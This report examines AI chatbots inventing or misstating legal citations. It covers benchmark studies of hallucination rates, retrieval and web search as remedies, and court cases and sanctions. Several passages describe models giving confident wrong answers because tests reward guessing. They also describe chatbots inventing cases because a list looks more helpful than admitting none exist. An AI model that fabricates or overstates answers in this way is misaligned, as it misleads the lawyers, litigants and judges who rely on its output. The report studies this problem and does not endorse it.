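False answers are not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could train a chatbot to decline more often in the second stage of training, when they turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. But most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for declining.

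OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The last row of the table deducts one point for each wrong answer.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Points per 100 questions, with penalty | −51 | −4 |

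The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher than the newer model if only right answers count, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues recommend telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the average score only when the model was right more than nine times in ten. A lawyer might reasonably want a higher threshold for citations.

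Besides test scores, developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction and helpfulness, according to Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who co-founded an AI company, in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026). He calls the resulting systems "plausibility engines". A request such as Schwartz's "show me more cases" makes the problem worse, because a list of cases looks more helpful than admitting there are none.

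Long conversations add another source of error, because the model's earlier answers become part of the text it continues. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. ChatGPT's statement that "Varghese" was real may have been an example of this.

### Searching before answering

The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents, such as a legal database, then adds the best matches to the user's question and has the model write an answer based on them. This prevents many invented cases because the model can copy a citation from a real document. The search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misread what it is given.

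The best-known tests of both approaches are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues at Stanford asked general-purpose models about federal court cases. Lou and Shin report that hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Many of the same researchers then tested retrieval-based legal research tools from LexisNexis and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. These hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, according to *Commit or Abstain?*, although vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. Charlotin later compared vendors' old and new marketing and found that most had overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

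There doesn't seem to be a newer public test of the same products. The closest is *HalluHard*, which reuses many of the Stanford questions but tests general-purpose models. Fan and colleagues told the models to cite sources, asked two follow-up questions each time, and checked up to 1,500 claims per model on legal topics. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the source was wrong or did not support it. GPT-5 hallucinated 52.8% of its legal claims, and the newer GPT-5.2 hallucinated 46.4%. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 33.5% when it reasoned before answering, but adding web search did not lower it further (35.6%). For Claude Opus 4.5, search reduced the rate from 44.8% to 33.0%.

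These rates are much higher than the share of invented cases would be, because they include real sources that don't support the claim. Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure for questions about scientific research:

| Model | Source missing or wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
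| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Web search removed about four fifths of the bad references, but unsupported claims remained common. The models often couldn't open PDFs of research papers, so the second column may overstate the problem for court decisions available as ordinary web pages.

How often a legal AI system makes unsupported claims depends on its search method as well as its model. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight retrieval systems on EU data protection law and a national civil code. With a keyword search, 20% of GPT-5's answers on data protection and 8% of those on the civil code contained at least one unsupported claim. With a search that matched meaning instead of keywords, those rates rose to 36% and 22%. The highest rates, nearly half of answers, came from systems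 that used a small model.

The 20% figure came from GPT-5, even though only 1.5% of the claims in its data protection answers lacked support. Those answers made about 18 claims each. Questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally produced fewer hallucinations than those written from an ordinary citizen's, which supports Lou and Shin's argument that people without lawyers get worse answers. The study covers European legislation, so its percentages can't be applied directly to US case law.

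A model can give a misleading answer even when the text it retrieves is correct. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) describes models that receive the right legal material and then distort it or generalise too far. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a dissent, a trial court's decision and a binding statute can't support the same claims, even if all three are real. For example, a search might return a dissent because it matches the question well, and a model might then present it as the law.

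*Commit or Abstain?* found that 933 of the 2,203 matters on Charlotin's list, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 in late 2023 to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They took real filings with hallucinated citations and reconstructed prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt was for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving a plaintiff's court fees. It included details of her irregular pay as a substitute teacher and her debts, and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

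The 92 prompts produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and CourtListener. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the name belonged to a different case. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

Liu and colleagues chose the best earlier release for their comparison, which makes a later rise look larger. But with roughly a thousand citations per model, false citations rose from about 12 to 66, an increase too large to dismiss as chance.

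Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones. Other decisions had cited the typical case from GPT-3.5 more than 500 times, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. Obscurity alone can't explain the later rise in errors, because the GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases, yet one GPT-4o release had the fewest false citations of any model.

Eight models each responded to 92 prompts, producing 736 documents with an average of about 11 citations each. The first two rows of the table use that average, and the last two use hypothetical citation counts to show what happens when newer models cite more.

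| Share of citations that are false | Citations per document | Expected false citations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 11 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 11 | 0.72 | 53% |
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 5 | 1.25 | 76% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 20 | 1.31 | 74% |

At the lower rate, there would be about one false citation for every seven documents on average. At the higher rate, there would be nearly three for every four documents, although some documents would contain several and others none. The last column assumes that errors occur independently. If they cluster, fewer documents are affected. The last two rows show that a model can make far fewer errors per citation and still put as many false citations in each document if it cites more.

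All the experiment's prompts came from filings that already contained errors, so they may be harder than typical legal work. But the count leaves out misquotations, wrong pincites and misrepresented cases, as well as paid models and legal research tools, and it ends before 2026. In their companion article, the researchers limit their conclusion to free and low-cost models and suggest that chatbots should decline legal questions they can't handle or pass them to a stronger model.

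### Models of 2026

The clearest sign of progress since then comes from a test of general knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The test, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law. The test's hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. If a model gets 79 of 100 questions right, answers 5 wrongly and declines the other 16, its rate is 5 out of 21, or 24%.

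In November 2025, the lowest rate of any model was 26% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By late 2026, two Gemini 4 models had reached 4% on a revised version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis. The gap is large, though the revision makes the comparison inexact.

A model can have a low rate but little knowledge of the law. The next lowest score, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that must achieve it mainly by declining often. The Decoder noted that larger models in the 2025 results gave more right answers but did not consistently guess less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, had more knowledge than its competitors but declined less often when it lacked an answer, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*.

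The legal evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir gave models passages from US court opinions that cite a case and asked them to choose which of five statements described what that case decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the right statement with a similar one from another case. The models could always answer "none of these", but six text-generating models picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of the altered questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had the highest. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 were in between.

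This resembles a database search that returns several similar cases but misses the right one. Demir used inexpensive models with little reasoning, so stronger ones might do better. The task was also multiple choice, and a model that picks a wrong answer from a list might not make the same mistake when drafting a brief.

Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested stronger models on writing briefs, in part by letting them search CourtListener. The cases they cited were real, but Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, conceded points unnecessarily, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers a connector that gives ordinary AI assistants the same kind of access to CourtListener, so they can look up cases instead of guessing.

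### Do better models explain the decline?

The Princeton results show that newer free models are not necessarily better, but they don't refute Charlotin's explanation to Robert that the 2026 decline is largely due to better models and tools. The experiment ends with a model from late 2025, and recorded cases seem to have peaked in early 2026. Because decisions often come months after filings, his explanation would require AI to have improved for ordinary users by about spring 2026.

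Web search may matter more than the choice of model. In the *HalluHard* results on scientific research, it removed most of the bad references. Most recorded court cases involve at least one invented authority, so the number of cases could fall if more people used chatbots that search first, even if misreadings stayed as common. According to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), people who filed hallucinations were most often using chatbots, so retrieval in specialist legal products would have less effect.

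A moderate improvement would be enough to explain the decline, which was about 12% after allowing for missing decisions. If the number of AI-drafted filings had grown by a fifth over the same period (a hypothetical figure) and nothing else had changed, the share with hallucinations would have had to fall by about 27%. Adding search to a popular free chatbot could plausibly cause a drop of that size, but so could lawyers checking their citations more often.

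The best way to test Charlotin's explanation would be to run the 92 Princeton prompts on each free default model of 2026, with web search available whenever ordinary users have it. If false citations per document did not fall between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, better AI probably would not explain the decline.

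## What harm do false citations do?

The best-documented harm is the time and money that judges and opponents spend exposing false citations. Errors that nobody catches could do more damage, because a judge may rely on them. A judge relied on invented cases in a Georgia divorce, although it isn't clear that they changed the result.

### The cost of catching them

A chatbot can invent a case in seconds, but confirming that the case doesn't exist takes much longer. When a lawyer in Georgia cited a nonexistent "Johnson v. Johnson", the state's appeals court searched for it by name, by citation and by what it had supposedly decided (*Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins 2025).

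False statements about real cases take even more work. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, misquoted or misdescribed three real decisions in eight places in a brief about whether to add documents to the record in a lawsuit over military health coverage. After the plaintiff reported the errors, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina ordered Renfer to respond and then to explain why he should not face sanctions, heard his sworn testimony, and wrote an 18-page ruling about his conduct. The ruling came more than four months after the brief.

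Other judges have complained about the lost time. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, who wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding AI errors. The lawyer in front of her had cited only one real case, and his opponents had supplied it. In New York, Judge Lee Dunst found that five cases cited in a motion did not exist, so he had to research how other courts handle AI misconduct instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

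Awards of legal fees give some idea of what opponents spend. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. In August 2026, a California appeals court ordered a self-represented couple to pay their opponents' legal fees for the whole appeal and left the trial court to work out the amount, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

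Even when a court awards legal fees, much of the cost can remain unpaid. One plaintiff sued Verisign and ICANN, which help run the internet's address system, because he believed he had a right to single-character web addresses such as "a.com". Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for looking up fake citations and responding to his other filings. The judge awarded its clients more than $66,000, a little under a third of the request. If the plaintiff caused all the work in the request, about $144,000 of the cost was not reimbursed.

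Bloomberg Government reported in March 2026 that the plaintiff had appealed against both the dismissal of his case and the fee award. His 456-page opening brief consisted mostly of motions he had already filed. The trial judge had criticised at least two of those motions for hallucinated citations, so the same errors were now before a second court.

Lawyers who defend companies say that self-represented opponents who use AI are expensive even apart from false citations. Kristin White of the law firm Fisher Phillips estimated that such employment cases cost 10% to 15% more than usual because the plaintiffs file more motions, demand larger settlements and fight harder over evidence. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw said she had received responses to her filings within an hour. These are impressions from a few lawyers, and neither White nor Vu separates the cost of checking citations from the cost of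 answering more documents.

Some costs go unrecorded. A lawyer who no longer trusts the other side's citations may check all of them and find nothing wrong, and the client still pays for the time. Charlotin, who has read more decisions about false citations than almost anyone, nevertheless told Bloomberg Government that the problem was reasonable to accept in exchange for AI's benefits to the law.

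### Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI

In March 2026, an insurer tried to recover this kind of cost from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026). The insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, abuse of process (misusing court procedures) and tortious interference with a contract (wrongfully causing someone to break it).

In January 2024, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against Nippon under a contract in which she agreed to end her lawsuit permanently, according to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*. About a year later she tried to undo the agreement. Nippon alleges that ChatGPT convinced her to fire her lawyer and helped her write 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements, as ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. She then used ChatGPT to bring another lawsuit,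 according to Nippon's complaint.

Nippon says it spent $300,000 responding, or $10,000 per document if that covered only the 30 documents. But most of the alleged harm comes from the number of filings and the attempt to reopen a settled case, which would have cost Nippon money even if every citation had been correct.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes liability. In May 2026 it asked the federal court in Chicago to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). There doesn't seem to be a reported ruling yet.

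### Harm to the filer's own side

A lawyer who files invented cases can also hurt the client. In *Mata*, Castel warned that the client may lose "arguments based on authentic judicial precedents". In *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck two fictitious citations from a criminal defendant's brief, along with the arguments attached to them, and the appeal went ahead without those arguments.

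People without lawyers can hurt their own interests by relying on false citations. Vu told Bloomberg Government that AI can make up cases that convince litigants their positions are strong. Someone who believes an invented precedent is real may turn down a reasonable settlement, or keep litigating until the court orders them to pay the other side's fees.

A party can file false citations and still get what it wanted. Sullivan & Cromwell's clients received permission to gather information in the United States four days after the firm admitted its errors. In *Fivehouse*, the judge wrote in a footnote that Renfer's legal arguments were valid despite the fabricated quotations. The same ruling mentions a public defender who told the court, unprompted, that her sentencing memorandum cited hallucinated cases. The court let her file a corrected version.

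In such cases a real authority might have supported the argument just as well. The language model may have produced the false quotation because it resembles what courts often write on the subject. A judge who discovers the error can still find the correct law, but has to do some of the lawyer's work to find it.

### When a false citation gets into a ruling

In *Fivehouse*, the court also considered what would have happened if nobody had noticed. Some judges don't have time to verify every citation, and some clients can't afford to have a lawyer read every case the other side cites.

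False citations can end up in a judge's order, as they did in *Shahid v. Esaam*. Nimat Shahid's husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after notifying her by publication, which means by public notice instead of papers delivered in person. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the court to reopen the case in October 2023, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, opposed the request in a document that cited two fictitious cases, and the judge denied it in an order that relied on the same two cases.

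Lynch appears to have written the order as well. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders for them to sign. This probably explains how the fake cases got from one side's argument into the court's decision, though the appeals court made no finding about who or what had put them there. It could only speculate that AI was involved.

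Shahid found the fake cases and pointed them out in her appeal. Lynch's reply did not address this, and 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. On June 30, 2025, the appeals court vacated the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

The fake cases may have helped Shahid at this stage. Nobody had supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. Watkins held that the nonexistent cases rebutted this presumption. If the order had cited real but unhelpful cases, Shahid might have lost.

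The trial judge might have ruled against Shahid even without the fake cases. The appeals court said it couldn't meaningfully review whether the husband had searched hard enough. The clear harm was that she had to appeal, with the court's permission, to get a decision that did not depend on invented law.

### Two federal judges

Judges' staff can introduce errors too. Grassley (2025), the Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, questioned two federal judges in October 2025 about faulty rulings. Both admitted that someone in their office had used generative AI. The details below come from the judges' letters and from Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

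| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Case | *In re CorMedix*, a lawsuit by shareholders | *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* |
| Ruling | Refusal to dismiss the lawsuit | Temporary restraining order |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, for research with ChatGPT | A law clerk, for drafting with Perplexity |
| False content | Invented quotations and wrong case outcomes | Parties, allegations and quotations unconnected to the case |
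| What went wrong in the office | The intern broke office policy and told nobody | An early draft went out before the usual review |
| Who found the errors | A lawyer for CorMedix | Litigants in the case |

Neals wrote that withdrawing the decision had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel". The evidence mostly supports this. CorMedix had lost the motion, but its lawyer told the court that the company was not asking for reconsideration, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. But the faulty version stood for 23 days, and lawyers in other cases could have cited it in that time.

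An error in an order like Wingate's could do harm more quickly. A temporary restraining order requires someone to stop doing something immediately, before the court has fully heard both sides. Wingate (2025) had to explain how such an order was issued with material from outside the case.

Both judges learned of the problem from the people affected. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Wingate now requires a second independent review and a printed copy of every cited case, and Neals has since banned clerks and interns from drafting opinions or orders with AI.

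### Prosecutors and other government lawyers

False citations are especially worrying when someone's freedom depends on the ruling. In August 2025, the nonprofit Civil Rights Corps filed a habeas corpus petition for Kyle Kjoller, a defendant in Nevada County, California, who had been denied bail. The petition asked a court to decide whether his detention was lawful. The district attorney's response cited eight cases, three of which did not exist, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. According to Civil Rights Corps' *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations*, the response also claimed that an irrelevant part of the state constitution authorised his detention.

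Kjoller's lawyers noticed the errors and asked for sanctions. The trial court reversed its bail decision and held a new hearing, so the appeals court dismissed the petition as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide. The appeals court also refused to order the district attorney to explain the citations. In January 2026, the California Supreme Court told the appeals court to issue that order and said it could appoint a referee to hear evidence, according to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court orders sanctions hearing about DA's alleged AI briefing* (2026). Jenner & Block describes the Supreme Court's order as a "turning point", but the court did not find that anyone had used AI or impose a sanction.

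The district attorney's office first said that the faulty citations "belong to real cases", but in February it admitted that they bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that prosecutors there had filed false material in four cases over two months. Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, said in a sworn declaration that her supervisor had refused to let her report the errors immediately. Maxwell was trying to avoid sanctions herself, and nobody has tested her account in court. In August, the appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate.

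Kjoller was later convicted on felony firearms charges, according to Government Technology. The known false citations in his case concerned his detention before trial, so they are not evidence that the conviction was wrong. But they could have kept him in jail longer if his lawyers had not checked them.

A federal government filing about immigration detention cited "Taylor v. Hott" as a decision that a federal court lacked the power to review a refusal to release someone on bond. The judge could not find the case, and the cited page number led to a dispute about commercial arbitration, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Now Citing Fake AI-Generated Cases To Keep ICE Detainees Locked Up*. A judge who accepted the citation might have rejected the detainee's challenge without considering whether the refusal was justified.

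On November 17, 2026, the Justice Department's internal ethics office disclosed findings against two unnamed lawyers. One had used AI to draft a filing with invented quotations and then "knowingly and intentionally" misled the court about it, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). Bloomberg Law noted that the description matches Renfer, a civil lawyer whose brief did not put anyone's freedom at stake. Renfer blamed a clerical error in his written explanation and admitted using AI only when the judge questioned him under oath.

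The other lawyer had violated a protective order by uploading documents to a public AI service. This could harm the people whose information the order protected, but it is unrelated to false citations. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reports that the ethics office referred both lawyers to a unit that can recommend action by state bar authorities.

### Have false citations changed outcomes?

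There is little direct evidence that false citations have done harm. In a letter about Kjoller's case, 22 scholars warned that they could lead to wrongful convictions and unjustified detention. None of the cases described here is known to have led to a wrongful conviction, and it isn't clear that a judge in any of them would have decided differently without the false citation.

*CorMedix* comes closest to a test of whether such errors change the result, because Neals decided the same motion again without them and reached the same result. But a judge may be reluctant to change a decision he has already announced. His intern also had no stake in the result, whereas a lawyer or litigant usually files a false citation to support one side. The new hearing in *Shahid* could be a better test, because the winning side had supplied the invented cases.

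Known cases are also a poor guide to the harm from errors that go unnoticed. CorMedix was represented by a large law firm and Kjoller by a specialist nonprofit. False citations are more likely to succeed against someone who has no lawyer or never responds, particularly if the judge signs an order that the other side wrote. The loser may not appeal, so nobody may ever look up the cited cases.

An invented precedent could also affect a dispute even if it never persuades a judge. A tenant or debtor who reads in the other side's brief that courts always reject their argument might settle or give up. The court record would show only that the case had ended.

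Researchers could look for some of these errors by checking whether the cases cited in a random sample of trial court orders exist. They could then search the parties' earlier filings for each invented case. This would give a first estimate of how often false citations get past judges. To find out whether those citations changed the result, someone would still have to reconsider each decision using real law.

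## How do courts respond, and does punishment deter?

A judge who suspects that a filing contains AI hallucinations usually orders the person responsible to explain, often holds a hearing, and then decides on a sanction. Most recorded cases end without a financial penalty. When US courts make lawyers pay, the median amount is $3,000, although two lawyers in an Oregon case together owe more than $110,000. Nobody has shown that these penalties make false citations less common.

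### From suspicion to penalty

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, was suing the city over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. In late 2025 the two sides filed three documents that cited six invented cases in total. Neither side seems to have noticed the other's errors. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered them when she tried to look up the cases.

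On December 10 Aycock issued an order to show cause, which tells people to explain why the court should not punish them, and told the four lawyers to send her copies of the cases. Asking for copies is normally a good test of whether cases exist, although the lawyers in *Mata* responded to a similar order with decisions that ChatGPT had written. The *Withers* lawyers instead admitted that they had relied on unverified AI output, and both sides asked to file corrected documents.

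At a hearing in January 2026, the lawyers explained that on each side, a lawyer from another state had used AI and written the documents, which carried the signature of a local lawyer who hadn't checked the cases.

A hearing also lets the judge decide whom to believe. Kathryn Williams, who represented the city, said her research software covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. After Aycock expressed concern about this, Williams said the software was supposed to cover the whole region. Aycock concluded that Williams had known its limits and used it anyway. In a New York state court case, the judge likewise relied partly on "observing the witnesses" to assess credibility.

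Aycock used Rule 11 and the court's inherent power to punish abuse of its procedures. Under Rule 11, she asked whether each lawyer had made a reasonable inquiry before signing, so an honest mistake was no defence. The inherent power ordinarily requires bad faith. Aycock found that the two lawyers who used AI had acted in bad faith and that the local lawyers had only been careless, but she fined all four. The judge in *Mata* had to find bad faith even under Rule 11, so the same carelessness can lead to a fine in one part of the country but not in another.

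Aycock issued the sanctions order on June 8, almost six months after the order to show cause. She ordered Williams to pay $3,500 and Kathleen Wilson, who had drafted Withers' document, to pay $2,500. The local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each. Aycock also barred Williams and Wilson from appearing in her district for two years and removed the local lawyers from the case. She referred all four to the authorities that discipline lawyers, which can impose their own penalties.

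The clients suffered too. Aycock had cancelled the March trial, and both sides had 60 days to find new lawyers. Aycock would dismiss Withers's case if he neither found a lawyer nor chose to represent himself.

Opponents can also start the process. In the Chicago Housing Authority case, the plaintiff's lawyers told the court that a key case in the authority's brief seemed to have been "invented out of thin-air". The authority's law firm apologised and blamed one lawyer who had used AI, according to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*. The court still ordered everyone involved to attend a hearing.

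### What makes a penalty heavier or lighter?

Courts say they punish dishonesty more severely than the original mistake. In the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an immigration appeal, Mike Sethi filed a brief with two nonexistent cases. He called them "typographical errors" and asked to replace them with two real cases that had similar names, so "Lay v. Holder" became *Lai v. Holder*. Neither real case supported his argument.

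His colleague William Rounds told the judges several times that nobody had used AI, before conceding that it was possible. A law graduate without a licence had written the brief, and no lawyer had read the cases it cited. The two lawyers later admitted that AI had probably caused the errors. The court fined each $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The court said that an earlier admission and apology might have led to a lighter sanction.

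At the other extreme, lawyers can go unpunished. In *In re Whitehall Pharmacy LLC* (2025), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern and Western Districts of Arkansas withdrew its order to show cause and imposed no sanctions after the lawyers chose to report themselves to the state's disciplinary office.

Judges' explanations are better evidence of the value of candour than the amounts of the fines, because courts have different ideas of a normal fine. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026) compares several orders. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who drafted the document was honest, withdrew it promptly and paid the other side's fees, but was still fined $3,000. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

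A correction helps only if it fixes every error. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, lawyers suing the insurer used AI to outline a brief and sent the outline to another firm, which put the material in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked it. A special master, appointed by the judge to handle part of the case, could not find two of the cited cases and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two but sent back a brief that still contained about six AI errors. According to *AI in the courts* (Ehrlich, 2025), the special master considered this resubmission perhaps the worst part of their conduct.

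Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, made a similar mistake in a lawsuit against Nevada brothels. After one of the defendants pointed out false citations, the lawyers dismissed the objection as quibbling. They later filed an amended motion that still cited a nonexistent case and misrepresented a real one. Masnick (2026) says in the headline of *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* that the corrected version had "More Fake Cases", but the part of the ruling he quotes identifies only one.

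In the Nevada case, the group's lawyers argued that their position was still reasonable without the false citations. Courts tend to reject this defence. In *Withers*, Williams said she had described the law correctly even though her cases were fake, and Aycock quoted an Alabama judge who had called such a result "a stroke of pure luck". The Nevada defence also failed on the facts, because the group's new local lawyer admitted he could not find any existing Nevada law to support the argument.

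A client can lose the whole case when a lawyer repeatedly files false citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer filed more false citations in his response to the order to show cause, and argued in his defense that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinations. The judge entered a default judgment against his client. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) reports that she wrote she "must take a stand" because he had kept filing false citations.

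Training can count against a lawyer. Williams had attended courses that covered AI, and her firm required its lawyers to verify AI output. Aycock took this as evidence she knew the risk. Wilson had no such training and said she did not know what a hallucinated case was, but Aycock did not believe her and ordered her to take a course. In another case, a lawyer's clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft, so the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result unread. A Louisiana judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, according to AFP.

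Judges often impose smaller fines on lawyers who did not write the document. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who took responsibility for citations made up by ChatGPT was fined $5,000, and two others were fined $3,000 each, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026). Courts also consider who signed the document. The local lawyers in *Withers* were responsible for the citations because they had signed the documents. The local lawyer in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the Oregon case, had not signed the briefs, and the judge said that the lawyer would not ordinarily have had to check the citations, but sanctioned him for exercising no oversight at all.

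### People without lawyers

Judges are often more lenient with self-represented litigants. Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach, sued the Cherokee County School District in Oklahoma after losing both roles. He asked the court to sanction the district's lawyers for making false claims, and they replied that his own AI-assisted motion cited fictitious cases. They requested $7,000 for their time spent on the motion. In March 2026, a magistrate judge fined him $500 and warned that the next sanction would be more severe.

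Brownfield asked another judge to cancel the fine, arguing that courts should be more lenient with people who don't have lawyers, but the request failed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), he had already completed an $1,800 certificate programme on hallucinations and ethical AI, which cost more than three times as much as the fine.

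A $500 fine could burden someone like Brownfield more than a $5,000 fine would burden a law firm. Judges also have to preserve people's access to the courts. In an Arkansas case listed by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court orders on AI, the judge asked a self-represented plaintiff to explain two fictitious citations and warned of a possible $500 sanction.

This leniency has limits. Ehrlich describes a Missouri appeal in which a self-represented man filed a brief that a hired consultant had drafted and that contained fake citations. The court dismissed the appeal and ordered him to pay $10,000. In a Nevada case, a judge described a plaintiff's use of fake cases and refusal to take responsibility for them as another example of the abusive tactics that had led the court to end the case.

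### How large are the penalties?

Charlotin's list had 587 US entries involving lawyers when Vaquill counted them in October 2026, and 158 of them (27%) recorded a dollar amount. The median among those 158 was $3,000, counting awards of legal fees as well as fines. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries.

The cases in this table are not typical, but they show how much the consequences vary.

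| Case | Who filed the errors | Payment | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles insurance case, 2026 | State Farm's own lawyer | $999.99 | Below the amount that requires notice to the State Bar |
| *Withers*, 2026 | Lawyers on both sides | $8,000 | All four off the case, two barred from the district |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, 2025 | One side's lawyer | $10,000 | No legal fees for the other side |
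| *Lacey v. State Farm*, 2025 | Two firms suing State Farm | $31,100 | Briefs struck, request for evidence denied |
| Chicago Housing Authority, 2025 | The authority's lawyers | $59,500 | |
| *Couvrette*, 2025–26 | The plaintiffs' lawyers | $110,204 | Claims dismissed permanently |
| Nevada brothels, 2026 | Anti-pornography group's lawyers and local lawyer | The other side's legal fees | Filings struck, motion denied |

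Two of these cases involve State Farm. In *Lacey*, the insurer's opponents filed the false citations. CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) reports that in the 2026 case, lawyers for a former Los Angeles homeowner found hallucinations in State Farm's filings, and the insurer's lawyers admitted that AI had generated fake cases.

A judge sanctioned a lawyer $999.99 for AI hallucinations, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, which the judge presumably wanted to avoid. The notice might have mattered more to the lawyer than the fine.

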